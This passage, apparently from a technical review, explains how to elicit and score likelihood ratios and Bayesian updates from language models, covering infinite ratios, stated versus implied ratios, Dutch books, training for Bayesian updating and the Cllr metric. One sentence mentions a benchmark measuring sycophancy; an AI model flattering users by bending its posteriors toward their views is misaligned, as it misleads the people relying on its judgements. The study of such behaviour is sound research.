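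As in forensic science, test problems must resemble real cases. A voice comparison system that works on studio recordings may fail on telephone calls. For a language model, the test should match real use in the model version, the wording of the prompt, the length of the case file and whether the model can run code. The embolism study shows how much wording alone can matter.

The conversation history also matters when choosing test cases. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compares two setups for predicting whether a patient will need a ventilator. In one, the model is given only the patient's record so far, while in the other it is also given its own previous assessment and must keep or revise it. A hospital that plans to pass old assessments to the model should include them in its tests.

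Researchers who ask for several probabilities must also choose whether to use one chat or separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models usually contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios when each question had its own chat. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of them. Answers in a single chat are more consistent because the model can fit new numbers to its earlier ones, so separate chats better show how much its judgement varies.

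### Asking for the ratio or for its two parts

The most direct method is to ask the model how many times more probable the clue is under one hypothesis than under the other. Murphy asked for the logarithm of this ratio. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, meaning the model treated evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it. This method did worse than the alternative in every comparison. The question requires several steps to produce one number, and a model might do better with the plain ratio. Still, Murphy's result is a good reason not to rely on a direct request alone.

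An evaluator can instead ask for the two conditional probabilities and divide them. The evaluator can then trace a wrong LR to the numerator or the denominator, and can see when the model gives either probability as zero.

Vitali and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models, the hospital question 420 times each. In 99 to 100% of trials, the models gave exactly 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If a model also gives 30% for doctors, the LR is 0.30/0, which is infinite. The posterior is then 100% for any prior above zero, and ordinary evidence, such as a staff list that names the person as a nurse, could not lower it.

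The same thing happened with a pilot and a flight attendant, where the clue was that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. In that case, 99% of GPT-4o's LRs and 96% of Claude's were infinite. People who answered the hospital question in an earlier study tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100% when it gave the conditional probabilities first, but the median was 95% when it gave the prior and posterior first. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the largest possible, the effect of order was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. Perhaps the models, having written a conditional probability of 0%, gave the posterior it implied. A posterior of 95% cannot come from an infinite LR, so the two orders produced different assessments of the same clue.

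### How to deal with infinite likelihood ratios

An answer of 0% may be rounded, because a model that answers in whole percentages will write 0% for anything below 0.5%. If the numerator is 30% and the denominator is such a rounded 0%, the LR is at least 0.30/0.005, or 60, but the answer sets no upper limit on it.

Evaluators usually replace zeros with a small number, called a floor, but the choice of floor can determine the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses a floor of one in a million for posterior probabilities. Applying that floor to the nurses would raise the LR from at least 60 to 300,000. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, an LR of 60 gives a posterior of about 6%, while an LR of 300,000 gives 99.7%.

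The evaluator should therefore choose the floor before seeing the answers, and set it no lower than the available data can support. Records for 1,000 nurses, for example, cannot support a floor far below 1 in 1,000. The evaluator should also report how many answers the floor changed. In the hospital experiment it would have changed nearly all of them, so the LRs would have come from the evaluator rather than the model. Leaving the zeros in place would not work either, because one infinite LR in favour of a false hypothesis makes Cllr infinite.

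A finer question may be better, such as how many nurses in 100,000 perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji did not try this, and a model might still answer "none". But an answer of 20 would be usable, and an evaluator could compare it with employment data.

### Asking for probabilities before and after the clue

The evaluator can also avoid mentioning LRs, and instead ask the model for the probability of the hypothesis before and after giving it the clue, then calculate the implied LR. This matches how people use chatbots, since they mostly want to know whether something is true.

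The method is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the prior is 100%, the clue cannot raise it and the implied LR is undefined. Rounding also distorts the implied LR more near these extremes. A model that moves from 98% to 99% has an implied LR of about 2, but the unrounded probabilities could be 98.4% and 98.6%, which give an LR of 1.15.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measures how often models give such extreme answers and whether asking a different question helps. Each test case has a photo caption, a statement about the scene, and a new sentence that people wrote to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion. Jhang asked for the probability of the statement with and without the new sentence, in separate chats. Jhang requested one number in some prompts and five estimates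 with weights in others, then averaged the five.

| Model | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one number | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

(An extreme answer is 5% or lower, or 95% or higher. Movement is the average change in the expected direction.)

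Asking for five estimates produced fewer extreme answers, but the smaller models then responded much less to the evidence. Averaging the estimates pulls them towards the middle, which would make strong evidence look weak. In 14 of the 15 model set-ups that Jhang tested, using only the highest-weighted estimate kept more of the shift in response to the evidence than averaging did.

With the single-number question, GPT-6.1 Sol's probability did not change after about 8% of the new sentences, and the two smaller models' probabilities did not change after 16 to 29%. Each unchanged answer has an implied LR of exactly 1, although in some cases the model probably rounded away a small change.

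Jhang does not say whether the movements were the right size, because the cases specify only a direction. Percentage points also cannot replace LRs. A 25-point rise from 50% to 75% has an LR of 3, while a 4-point rise from 95% to 99% has an LR of about 5.

The study also compared prompts that introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" to prompts that presented it as hearsay, with "Someone said that". The hearsay wording reduced the movement by a statistically reliable 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups.

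Some reduction is correct. Suppose a fact holds in 50% of cases where H₁ is true and 5% of cases where H₂ is true, so its LR is 10. A speaker asserts it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it isn't. The LR of the assertion is then:

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.50 / 0.23 ≈ 2.2

The report is much weaker evidence than the fact, but it still favours H₁. It would favour H₂ only if the speaker were more likely to assert the fact when it was false than when it was true. Yet the hearsay wording also increased the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction, from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2 and from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of these answers may have been counted as wrong because of labelling errors, since Jhang disagreed with 3 of 20 labels in a spot check. But both wordings used the same labels, so labelling errors can't explain the increase.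 An evaluator should decide whether a clue is an established fact or a witness's claim, and word the prompt accordingly.

### A worked example from 2023

Researchers can calculate implied LRs from older studies that had a different purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five short medical questions that 553 clinicians had already answered in a survey. They ran each question 100 times and compared GPT-4's probability estimates before and after a test with reference ranges from the literature. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate what calculating implied LRs can show.

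For pneumonia, GPT-4's median probability was 72% before the test and 95% after a positive result:

implied LR = (0.95 / 0.05) / (0.72 / 0.28) = 19 / 2.57 ≈ 7.4

The clinicians went from 80% to 95%, which gives an LR of about 4.8. The reference ranges were 25–42% before the test and 46–65% after it. Pairing either the low ends or the high ends gives an LR of 2.6. Both GPT-4 and the clinicians overrated the test, GPT-4 by more.

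The same calculation works for most of the other results:

| Test result | Reference LR | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, positive | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Pneumonia, negative | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer, positive | 15 to 33 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, positive | 2 to 3 | 72 | 21 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, negative | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

As Rodman and colleagues reported, GPT-4's probabilities had smaller errors than the clinicians' after every negative test. After a negative pneumonia test, GPT-4 gave 25% and the clinicians 50%, and the reference was 10–19%. But GPT-4 treated the test as far stronger evidence than it is, which partly made up for a prior that was much too high. For ischaemia, a restricted blood supply to the heart, GPT-4's median probability rose from 3% to 5% after a negative test.

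Breast cancer shows the reverse. Clinicians estimated a 50% probability of disease after a positive test, far above the reference range of 3–9%, while GPT-4's estimate of 8% was within it. The clinicians' LR was about right, but their estimate was too high because they started from a prior of 5%, when 0.2–0.3% of such patients have the disease.

These LRs are rough. They are ratios of medians rather than medians of each respondent's ratio, and the reference values depend on how the ends of the ranges are paired. The most generous pairing for pneumonia, from 25% to 65%, gives an LR of 5.6. By that standard, the clinicians' LR would be acceptable but GPT-4's would not. GPT-4's LR for breast cancer uses a prior of 1%, so rounding the prior could change it a lot. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that the survey's blunt questions could account for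 some of the clinicians' high probabilities.

One of the remaining two questions described a patient as having a urinary tract infection when the patient actually had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. GPT-4 raised its estimate from 26% to 90% after a positive test, against a reference of 0–8%, probably because it relied on the diagnosis given in the question. The error was therefore more about the hypothesis than the strength of the test. On the other question, a purely statistical problem, GPT-4's median answer was the correct 2%, while the clinicians' was 95%. So GPT-4 could already do the arithmetic in 2023, but it had trouble estimating the strength of real tests.

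No one appears to have directly repeated this comparison with current models. The embolism study is more recent, but it collected risk categories instead of probabilities, so it yields no implied LRs.

### Reading the model's token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can read these probabilities for some models, but they may not reflect the model's real opinion.

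Gao and colleagues asked two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether each of their hospital patients had the disease, and compared the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". The resulting probabilities all lay between 32.3% and 33.7%, so the odds for the two most different patients differed by a factor of only 1.07. The models ranked the patients no better than chance, and asking them to state a percentage worked no better.

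Token probabilities can also follow the wording of a case instead of its meaning. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) includes an example with five pieces of evidence, two of which contain phrases that, read literally, point to state B. Almost all of the token probability went to B, but a calculation that used all five pieces and the prior gave state A a probability of 94%.

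*Truth in Contrast* uses the numbers in a way that is closer to an LR. The model reads a prompt that introduces true statements, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the text of a claim. They repeat this with a prompt that introduces false statements:

log LR = log P(text | "true" prompt) − log P(text | "false" prompt)

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that the raw probability of a sentence falls with its length. Rare words also lower it. Both effects occur under both prompts, so much of their influence cancels in the subtraction. An evaluator could use the same method for a clue by describing each hypothesis in turn and comparing the probability of the clue's text under each description.

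Across eight languages, the contrast had an average calibration error of 0.115, while comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" as answers had an average error of 0.206. The two methods distinguished true claims from false ones about equally well.

But the researchers divide the log ratio by the number of tokens in the claim. For a claim of 20 tokens, this turns an LR of 100 into one of 1.26, so most of the final probabilities stay close to 50%, which is largely why the method is well calibrated. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Without the division, the output would be an LR for the text, which still depends on how people write about a fact as well as on how often the fact occurs.

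### Rating how typical the clue is

Murphy's preferred way to elicit an LR avoids probabilities altogether. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, receives one hypothesis as if it were true and rates from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence looks. A separate call does the same for the other hypothesis. With r₁ and r₀ for the two ratings, the LR is:

LR = (r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)

The added 0.5 prevents division by zero. Ratings of 10 and 0 give the largest possible LR, 10.5/0.5 = 21, so the method cannot produce the infinite values that Vitali and Banaji found. But it also cannot express strong evidence such as a DNA match, and a clue that seems twice as typical may not be twice as probable.

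Murphy used these LRs to forecast events. The program starts from a market price, or 50% if there is none, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each batch of search results. *LEAP* (2026) similarly assigns a likelihood to each clue and computes the posterior with a formula. Murphy compared his explicit method with a holistic one, in which the model keeps a written summary of the evidence and states a new probability after each search. Both methods used the same search results for 80 questions. On the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50, the starting probabilities alone scored 63.1, the best explicit version 65.7, and the holistic method 70.4.

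The explicit method did worse even though Murphy had tuned it on the same questions. The tuning raised every LR to a power between 0 and 1, partly because search results overlap, so multiplying their LRs counts some evidence twice. The best power was 0.35, which reduces the maximum LR from 21 to 2.9. When the model rated raw search results without seeing the earlier evidence, the best power was 0.05 and the forecasts barely improved on the starting probabilities.

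Someone who only wants good forecasts should therefore let the model update holistically, at least with models like these. But better forecasts don't show that the holistic method weighs each clue correctly. In one run, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The probability rose from 5% to 65%, an implied LR of about 35, when the model found the president's order and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. At the end it dropped from 65% to 28% with no new search result, because the model had reconsidered background information it already had about the site's old-fashioned maps. The site did not change the name in time, so the drop improved the forecast. But an evaluator can't assign the drop's implied LR of about 1/5 to any new clue.

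## Checking that the model's updates agree with its own likelihood ratios

An evaluator can compare a model's stated and implied LRs for the same clue even if nobody has measured the clue's true strength.

### Running the test

Suppose the hypotheses are that an invoice is fraudulent (H₁) or genuine (H₂). The clue is that the supplier's bank details changed last week.

1. In one chat, ask for the probability of H₁ without mentioning the clue. The model answers 20%, so the prior odds are 1 to 4.
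2. In a new chat, tell the model that the invoice is fraudulent and ask how probable the clue is. It answers 60%.
3. In another new chat, do the same for a genuine invoice. It answers 6%, so the stated LR is 60/6 = 10.
4. In a fourth chat, give the clue and ask for the probability of H₁. The model answers 50%, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1 and the implied LR is 4.
5. Take the logarithm of both LRs and plot them as one point, with the stated value on the horizontal axis and the implied value on the vertical. Repeat for many clues.

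A coherent model would have answered 71% in the fourth chat, because 10 × 1/4 gives odds of 2.5 to 1.

The chats need to be separate so that the model can't fit its last answer to the first three. The prior also needs its own chat because, as *LEAP* notes, a prior formed after reading the evidence already includes it, and Bayes' rule would then count that evidence twice. The prompts must present the clue consistently, either as a fact or as someone's claim.

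Three numbers summarise the plot:

- The correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.
- The slope of the fitted line compares the size of the updates with the size of the stated LRs. At 1 they match. Below 1, the model moves its odds less than its own LRs require, and above 1 it moves them more.
- The share with the same sign is the percentage of clues for which both LRs favour the same hypothesis.

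The correlation can be high even when the slope is wrong. For example, a model might state likelihood ratios of 4, 25 and 100 for three clues but multiply the odds by 2, 5 and 10. On log scales, the points lie exactly on a line and all the signs agree, but the slope is 0.5 instead of 1, and the strongest clue multiplies the odds by only a tenth of its stated ratio.

A slope below 1 also doesn't show whether the updates are too small or the stated LRs are too large. Igoe and colleagues compared updates with what turned out to be true, and in their test a slope below 1 meant that the updates were too large. A model can have a slope below 1 on both tests if it updates less than its own LRs require but more than the evidence justifies.

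Researchers also use parts of this test for other purposes. For example, *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy by comparing a model's posteriors with those its own priors imply.

### Results for base models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports the full comparison for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. The researchers read the probabilities each model gave to particular words.

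In one example, a speaker who has been discussing literature says "My favourite author is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words to get the prior odds. They then insert a remark that the speaker prefers reading "social observers" and compare the names again to get the posterior odds. For the stated LR, the speaker names an author first, and the researchers measure how probable the remark is after each name.

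GPT-4o wrote the material, which covered ten categories such as novelists. Each category had at least five options, 20 clues and three opening conversations. Pairing the options produced 6,460 comparisons per model, but these used only about 200 different clues, each appearing in about 30 comparisons.

The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model from each family:

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Same sign |
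|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.6 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.0 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 / 10.3 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 / 8.0 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 / 14.8 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

Larger models were more coherent. The correlation rose with size in every family shown, and the slope did too, except in GPT-2. But every slope was far below 1. The larger Llama model's slope was 0.457, so when its own LR was 100, it multiplied the odds by only about 8 (100^0.457). Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would then become about 1 to 120, instead of the 1 to 10 that its LR implies.

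Even the best model updated in the opposite direction to its stated LR about a quarter of the time. Some of these reversals matter little, because the researchers asked GPT-4o to include clues that favoured none of the options. The LR of such a clue should be close to 1, so a tiny change can move it to the other side of 1.

Imran and colleagues also considered scoring models by the average squared gap between the two log LRs. They rejected this because a model that gives every word the same probability would score perfectly, since all its LRs would be 1. The correlation avoids this problem but ignores the size of the updates, so evaluators need to report the slope too.

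### Reasons to doubt the low slopes

Random error in the stated LRs flattens the fitted line even if the model's updates are the right size. If all the scatter in the plot came from such error, the true slope would be the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For the larger Llama model that is 0.457/0.739², or about 0.84. The same correction gives slopes of 0.74 to 0.93 for the larger models in all five families. These are still below 1, even though the assumption is the most generous to the models, but the true shortfall could be much smaller than the measured slopes imply. An evaluator can reduce this error by describing each clue in several ways and averaging the log LRs.

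The slope also fell as the wording of the clue became less probable. Under Bayes' rule, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a clue with probabilities of 60% and 6% should have the same effect as one with 0.6% and 0.06%. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, treat this dependence on the ratio alone as the mark of complete trust in the evidence. They show that an agent who lacks it, but otherwise updates like a Bayesian, behaves like a Bayesian who is unsure how the evidence came about. Such uncertainty could explain the result, but so could the use of probabilities for whole phrases.

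Imran and colleagues themselves doubt that a phrase's probability is a good measure of a model's belief in what the phrase describes, or of the beliefs the model would act on. The phrase "social observers" may be improbable just because few people would use those words. Asking the model for percentages avoids this problem, but its answers may still be incomplete. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, models had information about a diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out.

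The study covers only base models, the largest with 14.8 billion parameters, so its slopes may not hold for the much larger chatbots people use today.

### Conservatism in people

People also tend to update too little in some experiments. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues used two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other with the proportions reversed. An experimenter picked a bag at random and drew chips from it. Suppose 8 of 12 chips were red. Each red chip has an LR of 7/3 for the mostly red bag, and the 4 blue chips cancel 4 of the red ones, so the combined LR is (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The bag is therefore 97% likely to be the mostly red one. People typically estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%.

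Those answers imply LRs of 2.3 to 4. The logarithms of these LRs are 25% to 41% of the correct value, which is close to the base models' slopes. Edwards called this tendency to update too little conservatism.

The resemblance is looser than it looks from the numbers, because the experiment compared people's updates with the correct LR, not with their own. Someone who answers 75% may have underestimated how strongly the chips favour one bag, or may have judged that correctly but updated too little. Asking people how probable the sample is under each bag would help separate these explanations, as the stated-versus-implied test does for a model.

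People aren't always conservative. Vitali and Banaji reanalysed 294 people's answers to the hospital question about a doctor and a nurse, and found that people's posteriors were close to those implied by their own priors and conditional probabilities. The posteriors of the two models they tested were also close, even though many of the models' LRs were infinite. But near 100%, a small difference in percentages can mean a large difference in LRs.

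### How much weight the prior gets

A model can also go wrong by changing the weight of its prior. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, study what happens when a model already favours an answer and a tool or user then proposes another. Across twelve models and more than ten million trials, they describe the outcome with an equation of this form:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + effect of the evidence

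Under Bayes' rule, the weight w that a model gives its own earlier view is 1. In nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their earlier view. The weight was higher when a user supplied the number than when a tool did.

One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, with a calculator that shows 137. Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time, and 1 in 100 of its errors would turn 127 into 137. The display then has an LR of 0.9/(0.1 × 0.01) = 900 for 137 over 127. If the model's own working favours 127 by 100,000 to 1, then by Bayes' rule it should still favour 127 by about 111 to 1 after seeing the display. A weight of 0.4 on the prior shrinks the prior odds to 100 to 1, so the model ends up favouring 137 by 9 to 1.

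This error makes the implied LR depend on the prior. With a weight of 0.4, a worthless clue would move odds of 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 16, an implied LR of 63, but would leave even odds unchanged. A test in which every case starts near even odds would therefore miss the error. An evaluator can catch it by presenting the same clue with several priors and checking that the implied LR stays the same.

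Discounting the prior can help a weak model, because its own answer is often wrong. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could improve weaker models and harm stronger ones. Models also often adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately, and in logic problems they did so 93% to 100% of the time. We therefore can't use a model's verdict on a piece of evidence to predict how much that evidence will affect its conclusion.

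Other experiments have found models updating both too little and too much. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 probabilities from Llama-3.1-70B during poker games. On average, these were slightly closer to a prior based on the cards alone than to a posterior that also used the opponent's bets. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) concludes that models probably overwrite most of their prior at the first update. That study used another model to infer the beliefs from written reasoning, so its evidence is less direct.

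### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, even though each bet is fair according to the bettor's own probabilities. For example, suppose someone gives one team a 60% chance of winning a final and the other team 50%. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first team wins, and 50 cents for a matching ticket on the second. If they buy both, they pay $1.10 and get back $1 whichever team wins.

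Probabilities that obey the basic rules of probability can't lead to a Dutch book. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that earlier models often broke these rules, in ways that resembled human errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests newer ones on three rules, using questions about future events. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three when each question had its own chat:

- An event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The model gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not.
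- An event can't be less probable than a narrower version of it. The model gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026, and 90% that it would close below $140.
- Two descriptions of one event must get the same probability. The model gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 10% when the question asked whether the toll would "reach four figures".

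Changing the wording in the last example multiplied the odds by 3.6, which shows how noisy an implied LR can be. If those two answers had been the prior and posterior for a clue, the clue would have had an implied LR of 3.6 despite containing no evidence. An evaluator can measure this noise by asking for the prior twice in different words and dividing the odds in the second answer by the odds in the first.

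Within one chat, Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. The rates across separate chats were much higher, partly because the researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer. At least one of their pairs also describes two different events, since a court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down. Qwen 2.5's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" could therefore be coherent, though the researchers counted them as a violation.

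A model can pass these tests and still update badly. For example, a model that always repeated its prior, whatever the evidence, would break none of the three rules.

### The effect of reasoning and code

*From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore also tests updating, using the game of 20 Questions. The model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. For each animal and question, the researchers separately obtain the model's probability of a "yes" answer. They combine these probabilities by Bayes' rule and compare the result with the model's judgement of how well each animal fits all the answers so far. This extends the stated-versus-implied test to a series of clues.

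The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p for the exact posterior of each hypothesis and q for the model's, it is:

divergence = sum over all hypotheses of p × log(p/q)

It is 0 when the two agree, and it becomes very large if the model almost rules out a hypothesis that is still plausible.

Without step-by-step reasoning, all five open models diverged substantially after a few questions. Their final probabilities for the right animal were also over 30 percentage points lower than those of a program that chose questions and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Reasoning greatly reduced the divergence in the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

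The same improvement appears in ProteinWorld, the invented world where the prompt gives every probability and the exact answer can therefore be calculated. In one example with four equally probable proteins, a measurement ruled out two of them and had an LR of about 29 for Xylocorein over Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave these two proteins 64% and 36%, an implied LR of 1.8. With reasoning, it gave 96.7% and 3.3%, which matched the exact posterior, and then used thousands more tokens to check that answer.

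The harder version needs a simulation. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors for one example, again with four equally probable proteins:

| Protein | Exact posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

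With reasoning alone, the model relied on invented simulation results and treated the evidence as favouring Somatoplexin over Chronocortin by 8 to 1. The correct LR was about 0.7, slightly in Chronocortin's favour. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties of each protein and ignored their variation. It then gave two proteins a probability of exactly 0%, which no later experiment could have raised. With code, it wrote a correct simulation, and all its answers were within about a percentage point of the correct ones.

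Both examples come from a single world each, but the averages over 40 runs follow the same pattern.

### Training a model to update

Developers can also train models to update more like a Bayesian. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a model recommends flights to a simulated customer (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later published in *Nature Communications*). In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights and then learns which one the customer prefers. The customer's choices are evidence of how much they care about price, duration, stops and departure time.

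A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing, so it learned almost nothing from the customer's choices.

The researchers then trained three small open models in two ways. One version learned from an assistant that always knew the right flight. The other learned from the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. Accuracy after five rounds was as follows:

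| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's choices worked better than training on the all-knowing assistant's, even though the program was often wrong, especially in early rounds. The program's choices show what a good guess looks like given the evidence so far. The assistant's choices use information that the customer has not yet revealed, so a model can't learn from them how much each clue should change its beliefs. The training carried over to hotel recommendations and to a shopping task with real products.

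*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trained Gemma models had learned beliefs about the customer or only how to make good choices. The version trained on the Bayesian program agreed with that program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on right answers 69%. The researchers estimated each model's beliefs from its internal activity, then calculated which flights it should recommend given those beliefs. The Bayesian-trained model did about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other model did not use some of the information in its beliefs when making recommendations.

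This supports the view that the training improved both a model's beliefs and its use of them. The evidence has a gap, though, because the researchers' accuracy in reading a model's beliefs in a given case did not predict how closely its choices followed the Bayesian program.

A model's good choices are only weak evidence that its probabilities are good. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for its decisions improved them without a matching improvement in its stated beliefs, while rewarding accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve decisions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models to write out a Bayesian teacher's beliefs as well as its actions. For example, in a task about decoding circuits, the model writes the probability of every entry in the circuit's table of outputs. An evaluator could check those probabilities directly, but could not do so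 if the model only named a flight.

### Why coherence is not enough

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a difference between a model's stated and implied LRs shows that at least one of them is wrong. LRs that agree may both still be wrong, as with the examiner who thought a common sole pattern was a hundred times rarer than it was.

Taking an incoherent model's stated LRs and applying Bayes' rule outside the model may not improve its answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence, some nearly Bayesian and others closer to a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that those probabilities describe the world wrongly.

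For example, suppose a clue has a true LR of 100, but the model gives an LR of 10,000. If its updates have a slope of 0.5, it multiplies the odds by the square root of 10,000, which is 100. The model is incoherent but reaches the right posterior, and making it coherent would make its odds a hundred times too high. Murphy shrank the elicited LRs in the same way to bring them closer to calibration. A slope below 1 can therefore correct for overstated LRs, but only cases with known answers can show whether the correction is right.

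The good results with reasoning and code don't remove this problem, because ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods. In the invoice example, suppose the model correctly estimates that 60% of fraudulent invoices follow a change of bank details, but the true figure for genuine invoices is 30% rather than its estimate of 6%. The model's LR would be 10 when the true one is 2, and careful reasoning would make its posterior agree with the wrong LR.

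## Scoring a model's likelihood ratios against known answers

The usual way to score a model's LRs on cases with known answers is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Speaker-recognition researchers introduced it in 2006, and forensic scientists have since used it for glass, faces, signatures and written text. The penalty for each case grows as the LR points more strongly in the wrong direction, so an LR of 1,000 in favor of a false hypothesis gets a much larger penalty than an LR of 2.

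### The formula and a small example

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over cases where H₁ is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) over cases where H₂ is true]

Suppose a model assesses eight invoices, of which four are fraudulent (H₁) and four are genuine (H₂):

| LR for a fraudulent invoice | Cost | LR for a genuine invoice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
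| 2 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 20 | 4.39 |
| **Average** | 0.58 | | 1.28 |

The Cllr is (0.58 + 1.28) / 2 = 0.93. A model that always answers "LR 1" has a Cllr of exactly 1, so this model does only slightly better. More than half of its Cllr comes from the genuine invoice with an LR of 20. If the model had given that invoice an LR of 2, the Cllr would have been 0.58.

An LR that points toward the right answer lowers the penalty by at most 1 compared with an LR of 1, but the penalty for a misleading LR has no upper limit. For a misleading LR of a million, it is about 20. A model that always answers a million to one, in one direction or the other, has to be right about 95% of the time to match the score of a model that always answers 1.

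An assessor gets the best Cllr on average by reporting the true LR, as van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues explain in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024). Suppose a clue is ten times as common in fraudulent invoices as in genuine ones. If the two groups count equally, 10 of every 11 invoices with the clue are fraudulent. The average penalty per invoice with the clue is then 0.44 for reporting an LR of 10, 0.62 for reporting 100, and 0.56 for reporting 3.

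Cllr is what machine-learning researchers call binary cross-entropy, computed on the probabilities that the LRs produce from even prior odds (*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, 2025). An evaluator can therefore convert each LR to the probability LR/(1 + LR) and use standard software, but must average the two groups separately so that the score doesn't depend on the share of fraudulent invoices in the test.

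### Discrimination loss and calibration loss

A high Cllr can mean that the model ranks the cases badly, or that it ranks them well but attaches the wrong numbers. To separate the two, researchers keep the model's ranking and replace its LRs with the ones that would have given the lowest possible Cllr. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds these values. For the eight invoices, it works as follows:

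- The two lowest LRs, 0.01 and 0.1, both belong to genuine invoices. The algorithm changes them to 0.
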